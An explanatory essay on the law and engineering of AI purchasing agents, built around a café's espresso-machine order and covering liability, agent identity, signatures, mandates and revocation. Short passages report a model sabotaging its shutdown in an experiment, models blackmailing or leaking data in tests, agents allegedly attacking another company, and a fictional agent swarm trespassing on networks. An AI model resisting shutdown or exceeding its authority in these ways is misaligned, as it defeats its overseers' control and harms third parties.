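Businesses have differed in whether they honor expensive offers made by their software. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its AI chatbot's buy-back offer because the offer was too good. A business can usually withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it, so a customer who hesitates may have no claim. By contrast, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive who honored the wrong prices his company's AI tools had quoted.

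The most prominent later ruling on an AI agent concerns hacking law, not contracts. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser whose built-in Assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order in August, reasoning that when a user gives the Assistant a task, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The judges limited the ruling to the facts of the case and set no wider principle on liability for agents, according to Retail Insight Network's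 *US court overturns Amazon injunction*.

Neither decision treats software as an actor in its own right, but they point to different companies. Air Canada answered for a chatbot on its own website, whereas Perplexity runs the Assistant for other people, which puts it in the position of the café's procurement-software firm.

### Whether existing law and engineering are enough

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in a 2024 essay that AI programs are risky agents without intentions, so the law should judge what the programs do by objective standards and hold responsible the people and companies that make and use them. By their reasoning, a business that replaces its purchasing clerk with software should owe others no less care than before.

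Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, also think that agents need no new status, but they rely more on engineering. They use agency law as a list of problems to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and doubt that rules written for humans are the best way to manage software. Much of the prevention would come from application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program makes requests of another. The company running an API decides which requests to accept, so the wholesaler could hold every first order above $5,000 until a person at the buyer confirms it. Desai and Riedl also rely on value alignment, which means training a model to avoid harmful behavior, and want developers to add the duty of loyalty that human agents owe. Better explanations of what an agent is doing would help users prevent or reverse its mistakes.

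Measures like these would catch many ordinary errors, but a spending cap has to apply to what the agent may promise as well as what it may pay. A $5,000 cap on the café's payment card would not have stopped the order for three machines, because the deposit was only $1,800.

Businesses can also agree beforehand on who bears the loss. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute had not yet approved them in May 2026. Such terms suit companies that trade with each other regularly, but they help a wholesaler less when a stranger contacts its selling agent.

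Strangers are a problem for the whole approach, because attributing an order to whoever uses the agent helps only if the wholesaler can find that person. The commissioners acknowledged in 1999 that proof would be the main difficulty with anonymous clicks on a website. If the "café" is a fraudster with a prepaid card, section 14 may give the wholesaler a valid contract with somebody it will never identify. Ayres and Balkin's standards of care have the same problem, since enforcing them also requires an identifiable defendant.

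Unforeseen harm is a smaller problem in contract law than elsewhere. The café cannot escape its order merely because the order was unexpected. But a stranger injured by an agent has no contract to enforce and must often prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for these claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger.

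A lawsuit in California may test how far existing law reaches. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), the state has sued OpenAI over an alleged attack by 700 of its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claim is against the company, as the tool theory would suggest. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that such incidents will make attacks by agents a foreseeable risk. If so, each incident would make the next negligence claim easier to win, but this would do little to help the first victims.

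The tool theory also assumes that the tool serves its user. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that the companies that design, build and market agents are "shadow principals" because they keep influencing what an agent does while it supposedly acts for the user. This influence can be direct. In the Perplexity case, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon, according to the court's opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court still attributed the access to the user.

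Suppose the procurement-software firm earns a commission on every machine and has tuned the buying agent to order generously. The wholesaler can still hold the café to the order. The Model Law does not affect any claim the café has against the firm, but the café would have to show that the tuning, not an honest misreading, led to the order for the third machine. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) expects this kind of problem. He doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of keeping a human agent loyal, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl's duty of loyalty would address the conflict directly, but the companies that profit from the conflict would have to build it in. Lee would adapt agency law to cover AI agents, while Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make them more visible and establish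 who is liable for them.

Dealing with agents without giving them any status resembles the Estrada doctrine, since a wholesaler can accept an agent's order without judging the agent's standing. If the deal goes wrong, a court looks past the agent to the party it acts for, roughly as the House of Lords did in *Carl Zeiss*.

Much of the evidence a court would need, including the café's instruction and the agent's logs, is on the operator's servers. The UNCITRAL guide acknowledges that the parties may be unable to get information about a system when a third party runs the system and the law protects the information from disclosure. A lawsuit might force the disclosure of some of it, but suing over $7,200 is expensive, and the wholesaler has to decide whether to set the machines aside weeks before any court could help.

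## Deciding what counts as one agent

Contract law can attribute an order to whoever was using the agent that placed it, but only after someone has identified that agent. A human purchasing clerk is rarely hard to identify, because a clerk is one person. An AI agent can be harder, because its operator can run it as one process or a thousand and can replace any part of it between messages.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a fictional story set in 2030. A homeowner lets a Claude agent speed up a slow internet connection, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some copies test the network and others consult a service based on GPT-7, while a group of small open-source Qwen agents probes the router and surveys nearby access points. All of them coordinate with Alexa, which manages the house. Three months later, two FBI agents visit the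 homeowner. The house has been getting online through its neighbors' networks, including a defense contractor's, and the FBI agents consider this a felony.

By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. They had consulted a network-mapping service called MeshBoost, which says it only relays its users' data. According to the logs, an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, and nobody admits to running it.

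It is unclear how many agents took part. The Claudes might be one agent, since they began as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The Qwens might be separate agents or only instruments of the Claudes. Arbel and colleagues add that an agent can receive new weights, instructions and memories a piece at a time until nothing original remains. A copy may include only the model, or also the conversation so far. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, so an observer has to guess from behavior which copies are pursuing the same goal.

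### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues separate two things people may want from an agent's identity. Thin identity links an agent's action to a responsible human or organization. Thick identity distinguishes one agent from others as a lasting actor with its own goals. In the story, the FBI would learn from thin identity whose Claude approved the connection. It would learn from thick identity whether that Claude was acting alone or with the seventeen copies, and so which software to restrain.

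Thin identity is already harder to establish than it sounds. The unclaimed Claude seems to have taken instructions from both Alexa and MeshBoost, so its name can't be traced to any one person. Everyone who runs agents risks being sued over what their agents do, so they have some reason to make those agents hard to trace.

Arbel and colleagues think that tracing every action to a person would not be enough, because that person may be abroad, dead or broke, or may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law can hold Walmart responsible if it ordered the killings or supervised the employee carelessly. But they think it would be perverse if the law could not also punish the employee, who knew the plan and could have dropped it without losing anything. An agent's goals come from a mixture of training data, rewards,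 the provider's instructions, the user's request and the circumstances, and no human fully controls the result. In simulated tests, leading models have sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked sensitive information when nobody had asked them to.

A law that acts directly on AI agents has to correctly define where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change how Betty behaves. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything, and only punishing both will deter them. Similarly, a wholesaler that bans one copy of a buying agent over false orders may not stop the false orders, because the other copies can keep ordering.

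The Walmart comparison is weaker for an ordinary purchase than for a killing. The employee has savings and freedom to lose, but the café's buying agent owns nothing, so the café or the operator has to pay any compensation anyway. The café can also prevent many bad orders fairly easily, by choosing a better agent or approving large orders itself, and liability gives it a good reason to. The argument for thick identity is stronger for an agent that runs for months with little supervision and harms people its principal has never dealt with. Arbel and colleagues would give such agents something to lose by having them run a new kind of company, the A-corp, whose assets a court could seize.

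### Whether a penalty can deter software

All of this assumes that agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues argue that deterrence depends only on behavior, so it can work on software even if software has none of the fear, pain and frustrated desire through which penalties work on people. An agent that moves its work to the cloud because the local hardware is slow is already responding to an incentive, and a fine that takes money it needs for its task is another incentive. In their online simulation, readers can watch language models change their choices as the legal payoffs shift.

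This is a good answer to the claim that software cannot respond to incentives at all. It is less convincing against the narrower worry that the penalty may never reach the software that made the decision. Suppose a copy of the buying agent runs for four minutes to compare prices. It may have no record that a court fined the café over an earlier copy, and it will have stopped running long before a court could act on its own conduct. A penalty can then work only through something that outlasts the copy, such as a shared budget, a shared memory, or a person who retrains or replaces the agent.

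Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. The model resisted less when the prompt asked it to allow "the machine" to be shut down rather than "yourself." Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt warned that this was their only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies, in which case deleting a single copy would be a weak threat. But if a small change of wording can alter the response, it may be hard to design a penalty that deters reliably. The experiment tested shutdowns on models that are now old, and fines may work differently.

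### What an identifier could refer to

A wholesaler cannot see an agent's goals, so it needs to record something easier to check. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority a principal has delegated. Businesses also use accounts, cryptographic keys and devices to tell agents apart. The table shows what happens to each of these when someone copies the agent, updates its model or moves it to another operator.

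| Candidate | After copying | After a model update | After a change of operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (the trained weights) | All copies share it, and so do unrelated agents | Ends | Survives if the new operator uses the same model |
| Instance (one user's running conversation) | Splits, so each copy needs its own identifier | The conversation can continue, but on a different system | Usually ends, unless the history moves and somebody links the two records |
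| Account | All copies can use the same login | Survives | An account with the operator ends; the café's account with the wholesaler survives |
| Cryptographic key | Any copy that holds the key can sign as the original | Survives | Survives if the key moves too, but the old operator may keep a copy |
| Device | Copies on one machine look alike; a copy on another machine looks different | Survives | Usually ends |
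| Delegated identity (authority traced to the principal) | Copies share a principal, and each can have narrower authority of its own | Survives, unless the principal approved only one model | The principal stays the same but has to authorize the new setup |
| Whole deployment (instructions, memory and software together) | Copies are parts of it, unless somebody runs a duplicate independently | Survives, with a new entry in its record | Survives if everything moves and the old version stops |

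Copying causes the most trouble, because anyone who has a model's weights can run many copies at once. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that only a tie to particular hardware could guarantee that an instance is unique. One way to create that tie is to keep the signing key on a chip that never releases it. But the key then identifies a machine, and a single conversation with a model may move between machines in several data centers. Many businesses identify agents much less precisely than this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. When agents share a key, twelve copies of one agent or twelve unrelated agents may look like a single customer.

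*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal for telling copies apart. Each instance would have an identifier similar to an aircraft's tail number, which picks out one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history. The identifier would have one part for the system and one for the instance, and would link to the system's documentation and a record of past incidents. If a user split a conversation into two branches, each branch would get a new identifier that pointed back to their common ancestor. A group of instances working together would get an identifier linked to those of its members. In the home-network story, investigators could have followed such links from a Qwen agent back to whichever agent started it, if every company involved had issued identifiers.

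Chan and colleagues acknowledge several ways around the scheme. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session to avoid the link. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer has no provider to issue an identifier, and a program that combines several companies' models may escape the notice of all of them. They therefore recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and think services should still admit agents without IDs. Arbel and colleagues count this among the proposals that could provide thin identity but not thick, because a record of which instances came from which does not show which of them share a goal.

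A model update raises a different question because it creates no copies but may change how the agent behaves. Chan and colleagues would change the system part of the identifier, since ChatGPT running on GPT-4 is a different system from ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) treat the model as replaceable and the lasting agent as its recorded identity, memory and software. They moved an agent already in use from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code (which also changed the model), and then changed its chat app from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, memory and 22 past task numbers all survived. In a separate test, agents carried a half-finished calculation from Codex to Muse, completed it there and returned to Codex. All five ordinary trials worked on the first attempt.

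These views are compatible if the record keeps the agent's name and notes the new model. But Zhao and Zhao do not claim that the agent behaves the same way after the move. The agent they moved had no unfinished task, and the calculations were simple and done under human supervision. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark of how faithfully agents keep to a declared identity, compares separate setups on different models and does not follow one agent through a move. Neither work shows whether the café's agent would bargain as well, or keep as strictly to its spending limit, on a new model.

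Moving an agent to another operator can also leave two versions running. Zhao and Zhao point out that if somebody copies an agent's files to a second server, both versions have the same identifier and memories, and both can claim to be the original. Their system stops the old version before starting the new one, and numbers each handover so that cooperating software can reject work from an outdated version. It cannot stop a thief who has taken a copy along with working passwords. Somebody with authority over the agent has to decide which version carries on, regardless of how alike the two are.

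### Checking several kinds of identity at once

Each candidate fails in some cases, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of evidence in its ABCD framework.

- A, the algorithmic fingerprint, includes a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if the weights do.
- B, the behavioral fingerprint, records how the agent performs over time, such as how quickly it responds and how often it refuses requests.
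- C is a cryptographic identity, with a private key that the agent uses to sign its messages.
- D, delegation, links the agent to a human owner and records what it may do and until when.

The paper supports the framework with three proofs and an invented example, but reports no tests on running agents. In the example, a trading bot normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The framework alerts the bot's owner if the response time differs from normal by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When it reaches 280 milliseconds, the owner gets an alert and withdraws the bot's authority to trade. A substitute model that responded in 230 milliseconds would pass this check. The proof about tampering has the same limit, because it assumes that replacing the model changes some monitored behavior by more than the threshold. A slow network could also cause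 a false alarm.

Another proof shows that an attacker who lacks the agent's private key has almost no chance of impersonating it, as long as nobody can forge signatures. That proof doesn't help distinguish between twelve copies that all hold the key. The remaining proof shows that the system carries out an action only while the owner's permission is valid.

In the café's case, an honest upgrade would be hard to distinguish from a malicious swap under the framework, since both change the model and probably the response times. The procurement-software firm would have to register the new model's hash before the move, and it would need the AI company to supply that hash because it only rents access to the model. Ramil and colleagues concede that their framework can prove who is liable but cannot make that person pay more than any money locked up in advance.

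### Twelve copies of the café's agent

Suppose the selling agent has quoted $5,100 for the two espresso machines. The procurement-software firm then moves the buying agent to a newer model and runs twelve copies of it to save time. One copy continues the negotiation and offers $4,800. The others are supposed to compare rival sellers, but one finds the quote in shared memory, misses the new offer and accepts $5,100. The wholesaler receives two messages in the café's name, each about two machines.

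If the wholesaler identifies its customer by the model, it no longer recognizes that customer after the update, and every other business using the new model looks like the same buyer. If it identifies the customer by the instance, it sees two buyers and may set aside four machines. A shared key would at least show that both messages came from the same source, but not which copy made the mistake.

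The wholesaler should therefore record the café chain as the buyer, along with the authority it delegated to the agent. Of the candidates, only the chain can owe $3,600 on delivery, and it stays the same through the copying and the update. The wholesaler should give the whole purchase one order number, so that the selling agent can ask whether the second message replaces the first before anyone reserves more stock. It should also log the key, instance identifier and model version with each message as evidence. If the chain later disputes the order, the log will show the operator which copy to investigate, and may show that complaints began with the new model.

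The spending limit has to cover all the copies together. If each of the twelve could spend $5,000, the café might owe $60,000. Otsuka and colleagues describe the usual principle that each step of delegation may narrow an agent's authority but never widen it. The café's operator could let one copy make commitments and the other eleven only ask for prices. The wholesaler should give the café one credit limit, regardless of how many copies contact it.

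If the café also changed its software firm before delivery, the order would stand, but the wholesaler would need the café to name the new agent and cancel the old one's authority. Otherwise the old agent could still redirect the delivery.

A wholesaler can identify the café by its legal registration, premises and staff, much as the Montevideo criteria identify a state partly by its population and territory. Replacing the café's model is like a change of government. On Taft's reasoning in the Tinoco case, the new model takes over the commitments that the old one had the power to make. This works only if the business outlasts its software, and a shell company may not. Two copies that both claim to speak for the café are more like the rival Carl Zeiss foundations, which shared a name and a past. Similarity doesn't show which copy's message counts, just as it didn't show which foundation owned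 the trademark, but the café's purchasing manager can usually settle the question with a phone call.

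## Checking an agent's credentials and authority

The wholesaler should treat the café chain as its buyer, but when the $4,800 offer arrives, the wholesaler has only a message with the chain's name in it. A six-step check would show whether the chain authorized the offer.

1. The buying agent signs its request.
2. The wholesaler's system finds the matching public key and verifies the signature.
3. It follows a credential from that key to the operator and on to the café.
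4. It reads the mandate to see what the café has allowed, up to what amount and until when.
5. It checks whether anyone has revoked the key, the credential or the mandate.
6. It stores a receipt.

Conventional software can do all of this in seconds. It's better to keep the selling agent's AI model out of the check, because a cleverly worded message might cause the model to accept a bad credential. The harder problem is that the pieces come from different systems. Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards, regulations and guidelines and found that none covers an agent's identity from start to finish.

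### Signing the order

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, software reduces it to a short number called a hash and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the resulting signature matches the message.

RSA, a widely used signature method, also works with numbers small enough to do by hand. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the hash of the café's order is 4. The agent raises 4 to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

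4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

The signature is 16. The wholesaler raises 16 to the 3rd power and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The result is 4, which matches the hash of the order received. If someone had changed the price on the way, the hash would almost certainly be different and the check would fail. In this toy version, a thief could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use a number with more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor in a practical amount of time.

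The wholesaler also needs to know where to find the public key. Web Bot Auth, a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, handles this for agents that use the web. Its draft protocol of September 1, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), has each agent send a web address along with its signature. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at that address, and the wholesaler's server fetches them to check the signature.

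The draft identifies an agent by its address rather than its key. The provider can therefore change keys and keep the same identity, by publishing the new key beside the old one and later removing the old one. The address is an unverified claim until the server has linked it to a key that matches the signature, and the draft forbids websites from basing any policy on the address before then.

Meunier and Major want to replace weaker signs of identity that websites rely on now. Any program can copy the label a browser or bot uses to identify itself. Internet addresses are hard to interpret because many agents run on computers rented from a cloud company. Giving every pair of agent and website its own shared password would be impractical.

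A valid signature shows only that somebody who holds a key listed at that address signed the message. The draft states that this doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. A fraudster can abandon one address and set up another. The protocol is meant to let honest agents identify themselves to websites when they return, so it would help the wholesaler much more with the café's sixth order than with its first.

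The signature may not cover the price. The draft requires the signature to cover the address of the website or page the agent is contacting. The $4,800 would probably be in the body of the request, which the signature protects only if the agent adds a hash of the body to the signed parts. Someone who copies a signed request may also be able to send it again, so the wholesaler should reject signatures that are too old and ignore any order number it has already received.

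### Tracing the key to the café

Under Web Bot Auth, the private key belongs to the agent's provider, so the signature on the $4,800 offer would identify the procurement-software firm, which may run agents for thousands of customers. The wholesaler still has to link this agent to the café.

If the café already has an account with the wholesaler, it can use OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account. The purchasing manager logs in and approves the agent, and the wholesaler's system issues an access token, a piece of data that the agent sends with each request. The token can allow orders but not changes to the delivery address, and it can expire after an hour. The café can cancel the token without changing its password.

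Many people give their agent their password instead. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a business then struggles to tell the agent from the human. If the café later denies placing an order, the login record won't show whether the agent or the human placed it. Tokens have a weakness too, because many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST points to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an addition to OAuth that also requires the sender to prove it holds a particular private key.

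OAuth doesn't help much with a first order from a stranger, because the wholesaler has no account to attach the token to. A verifiable credential suits that case better. It is a signed statement in a standard format that other organizations' software can read. The recipient can check the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer, much as a bar can check a driver's license without phoning the licensing office.

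The café chain would need two such statements. In the first, an issuer that the wholesaler trusts links the chain to its public key. In the second, the chain states that the buying agent acts for it, and signs with its own key. The second statement has to include the agent's public key, and the wholesaler has to check the order's signature against that key. Otherwise, a fraudster could copy the chain's credentials and attach them to a different message.

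For the first statement, the café could use a verifiable legal entity identifier (LEI). An LEI is a 20-character code for an organization, and the verifiable version is a digital credential that the organization can present. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees the system, now proposes using the credential for agents. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, describes the aim as showing who sent the agent, what it can do and for how long. Companies that trade in financial markets often have an LEI already, but a small café chain may not, and consumers cannot get one for their shopping. The credential also doesn't show whether the company has any money.

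KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) covers more of the chain. It uses verifiable credentials to record which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission, so two organizations can check each other's agents without arranging anything beforehand. The identity company Vouched donated KYA-OS in March 2026 to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops open identity standards.

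A product labeled "KYA-OS" doesn't necessarily do all of this. DIF defines three levels. Level 1 works with the ordinary login tokens companies already have, Level 2 adds credential-based delegation and support for revocation, and Level 3 adds permanent audit records. For a $4,800 order on credit, the wholesaler should ask for at least Level 2. DIF mentions demonstrations in which agents completed purchases with these checks, but gives no figures for errors or fraud.

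The café should run the same kind of check on the selling agent before it pays the deposit. It can start with A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and how to reach it, and the publisher can sign the card so that others can detect changes. But A2A leaves identity and authorization to other protocols, according to Otsuka and colleagues, so a signed card would not show that the bank account in step 6 of the purchase belongs to the wholesaler. The wholesaler would have to sign the bank details with a key that a credential ties to the company.

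### Reading the mandate

By this point the wholesaler knows that the café uses this agent, but it still needs the mandate to confirm that the café wants two espresso machines. The mandate below is invented for this purchase and does not follow any particular protocol's format.

| Field | The café's mandate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2217 | Lets the café cancel this mandate and count orders against it |
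| Principal | The café chain and its company registration number | Names who will owe the money |
| Agent | The buying agent's public key | Stops others from using a copy of the mandate |
| Operator | The procurement-software firm | Shows who holds the logs and can stop the agent |
| Goods | Two new commercial espresso machines | Rules out a third machine, or a grinder |
| Total limit | $5,000 with tax and delivery, for all copies of the agent together | Covers what the agent promises as well as what it pays |
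| Deposit limit | 25% of the price | Caps what the café can lose before delivery |
| Delivery | The new branch's address, by March 31 | Makes it harder for a thief to redirect the machines |
| Valid | March 1 to March 14 | Ends the power to place new orders but leaves earlier orders in force |
| Helpers | Allowed, within these limits | Shows whether the agent may pass on its authority |
| Status page | A web address | Tells sellers where to check for cancellation |
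| Signature | Made with the café's private key | Shows that the café approved these terms |

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a checkout mandate secures what the buyer is purchasing and a linked payment mandate covers the payment, according to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. This separation suits the café's deal, since the agent promises $4,800 but at first pays only $1,200.

According to the blog No Hacks, each mandate also has an open and a closed form. An open mandate holds the user's conditions for a purchase the agent will make alone, while a closed one is tied to a finished deal. The café would sign an open mandate for up to $5,000 on the first day, and a closed one would later record the purchase of the two machines for $4,800. Version 0.2 of the protocol added support for purchases with no human present. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry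 body that develops standards for passwordless login.

The café still wants to hide its limit. According to No Hacks, the checkout mandate goes to the merchant and the payment mandate to the payment companies. If the wholesaler has to compare the $4,800 order with the open checkout mandate, it may see the $5,000 limit. The café could hold the mandate back until the two agents have settled the price, but the wholesaler would then know the limit next time. The café's bank or software firm could instead compare the figures privately and sign a statement that the order is within the limit, but the wholesaler would then be relying on that company's honesty. A cryptographic range proof can remove the need for that trust by showing that the order is within the limit without revealing the limit, though it makes the system more complicated.

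The café may also have to change how it pays. The selling agent in the example sends bank details, but the initial version of AP2 supports cards and similar methods, with real-time bank transfers to come later, according to AP2's overview. Both sides also need to support mandates. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online stores and agents, a business lists AP2 mandates in a public file, but the feature applies only if the buyer's platform supports it too, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. The wholesaler therefore gains little protection from listing the feature unless it also refuses or limits orders that arrive without a mandate.

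Visa and Mastercard address this problem in card payments. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, according to Forkast's *What is agent identity*. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* reports that the protocol lets a merchant tell the bank that issued the card that a verified and authorized agent, not an unknown bot, started the payment. Banks otherwise tend to decline such payments, because an agent that works around the clock and retries quickly looks like an attack. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a comparison of payment protocols, describes Visa's system as built on signed web requests and Web Bot Auth, while AP2 carries the details of what the buyer authorized. Mastercard's counterpart to those details, Verifiable Intent, records what the user approved. No Hacks reports that Mastercard helped develop it, that the FIDO Alliance now has it too, and that AP2's mandates put it into practice.

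Diplomats have long carried a document much like a mandate, called "full powers." Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state uses it to name someone to negotiate a treaty or consent to it on the state's behalf. The other side checks that the document comes from the right authority and covers the treaty in question. A foreign minister doesn't need one, because the office itself proves the minister's authority. If an unauthorized person signs, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

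Under Article 47 of the Convention, a state that restricts its representative's authority to consent to a treaty cannot use that restriction to escape the treaty unless it told the other negotiating states beforehand. Under a similar rule for the café's secret limit, if the café shows the wholesaler a mandate without an amount, it should expect to be bound by a $7,200 order. The comparison is weaker on timing, because many treaties need ratification after signature, which gives a government months to reconsider, while the café's order can bind it at once.

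### Checking for revocation and keeping a receipt

Revocation means canceling a key, credential or mandate before it expires. The wholesaler could check with the issuer for revocation on every order, but a busy issuer might be slow or offline, and the issuer would learn where the café shops. Sellers can instead download a list of revoked credentials and reuse it for a while.

The delay can be expensive. Suppose the wholesaler downloads the list at 10:00 and again at 11:00. A thief takes over the buying agent, and the café revokes the agent's mandate at 10:05. The wholesaler still accepts the thief's orders for the next 55 minutes. At one $4,800 order a minute, the orders total $264,000.

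A total limit of $5,000 should stop the thief after one order, but only if someone tracks spending across all sellers. The wholesaler can count only its own orders, so the thief could show the same mandate to fifty other sellers, and each would see a valid document with the full $5,000 unspent. To prevent this, one party, such as the café's bank, has to keep a running total, and every seller has to reserve its amount there before accepting an order. That requires a live request for each order, which is probably worthwhile for a $4,800 order but not for a bag of coffee beans.

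Short expiry times also reduce the damage from a stolen credential. NIST observes that companies often run agents briefly but leave their credentials working for much longer. Under Web Bot Auth, a provider can withdraw a stolen key by removing it from its published list. Under the draft, the newest version of the list prevails, even if it omits a key that an older version included. But a server that keeps using an old copy will still accept signatures made with the stolen key.

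The date a revocation takes effect matters too. Haile Selassie lost the benefit of a court victory because Britain's recognition of Italy took effect from an earlier date. If the café reports at 10:05 that a thief took its key at 9:40, orders sent in those 25 minutes are in doubt. A thief can put any time on a message, so the wholesaler should use its own clock to record when each message arrives.

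A useful receipt contains the signed order, the credentials, the mandate, the result of the revocation check and the time of each step. It should also include the public key, because the provider may have removed it from its website by the time anyone sues. AP2 has a receipt for each of its two mandates, and its specification describes how the mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute. The café needs a copy signed by the wholesaler, because it has paid $1,200 and will have nothing else in return until delivery.

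The table sets out which part of the check each system serves.

| System | Steps it serves | What a successful check shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Signature and public key | Someone with a key listed at this web address signed the request | Who runs the agent, for whom, and with what authority |
| A2A agent card | Finding the other agent | The card has not changed since its publisher signed it | Whom the agent acts for and what it may do |
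| OAuth token | Authority, for an existing account | The account holder gave this access | Who is using the token, if it is a bearer token |
| Verifiable LEI | Credential | Which organization is behind the agent | Whether that organization will pay |
| KYA-OS, Level 2 | Credential, delegation and revocation | Which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission | Whether the order is one the principal would want |
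| AP2 mandates | Mandate and receipt | What the buyer approved, and for which payment | Whether the buyer can pay the $3,600 due on delivery |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Signature and signal to the card issuer | A verified agent started the card payment | Portable proof of the principal's instructions, as Birch complains |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Mandate | What the user approved | Whether the agent interpreted it sensibly |

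### Authority that passes through several agents

An agent may give part of its job to another agent. Suppose the café's buying agent asks a second agent to negotiate with the wholesaler, and the negotiator asks a third, run by a freight company, to arrange delivery. Each handover should narrow the authority:

- The café allows the buying agent to order two machines for up to $5,000 until March 14.
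- The buying agent allows the negotiator to order them from this wholesaler only, for up to $4,900 until March 7.
- The negotiator allows the freight agent to agree on a delivery date and spend nothing.

Each party signs the handover it makes and names the next agent's public key, so the wholesaler can follow the signatures back to the café. The authority at the end of the chain is whatever every handover allows. If the limits along the way are L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₙ, the last agent's limit is the smallest of them:

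L = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

The earliest expiry date applies in the same way. Even if the freight agent presents a document that allows it to spend $9,000, the wholesaler should treat its limit as zero.

Even if each handover narrows the authority passed on, an agent's helpers can together exceed its spending limit. Three negotiators with a limit of $4,900 each could spend $14,700 in total, so the shared limit that covers the agent's copies has to cover its helpers too. Someone has to enforce that limit by keeping the kind of running total described above.

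Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover of authority well, but that no deployed standard exists for verifying a chain of several, which they call the central gap in accountability. NIST mentions a specification under development, Transaction Tokens, that would carry the details of an authorization along a chain and help ensure that the authority narrows as it is passed on. Meanwhile, a developer in a hurry may give every helper the first agent's token, which could let the freight agent order machines.

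### NIST's work on agent identity

Federal agencies follow NIST's technical guidelines, and many companies use them too. In a February 2026 concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity center, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked industry how to apply existing identity standards to agents. They wanted to know how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to trace its actions back to a human's approval.

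The paper matters because it starts from standards that companies already use, including OAuth. The center plans to build a working example from commercial products and publish a guide to it. If that succeeds, software firms would have a common design to copy, which could make incompatible credentials less of a problem. But the initial project covers agents inside an organization that can see and control them. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources, which is how the wholesaler would class the café's buying agent, for possible later work.

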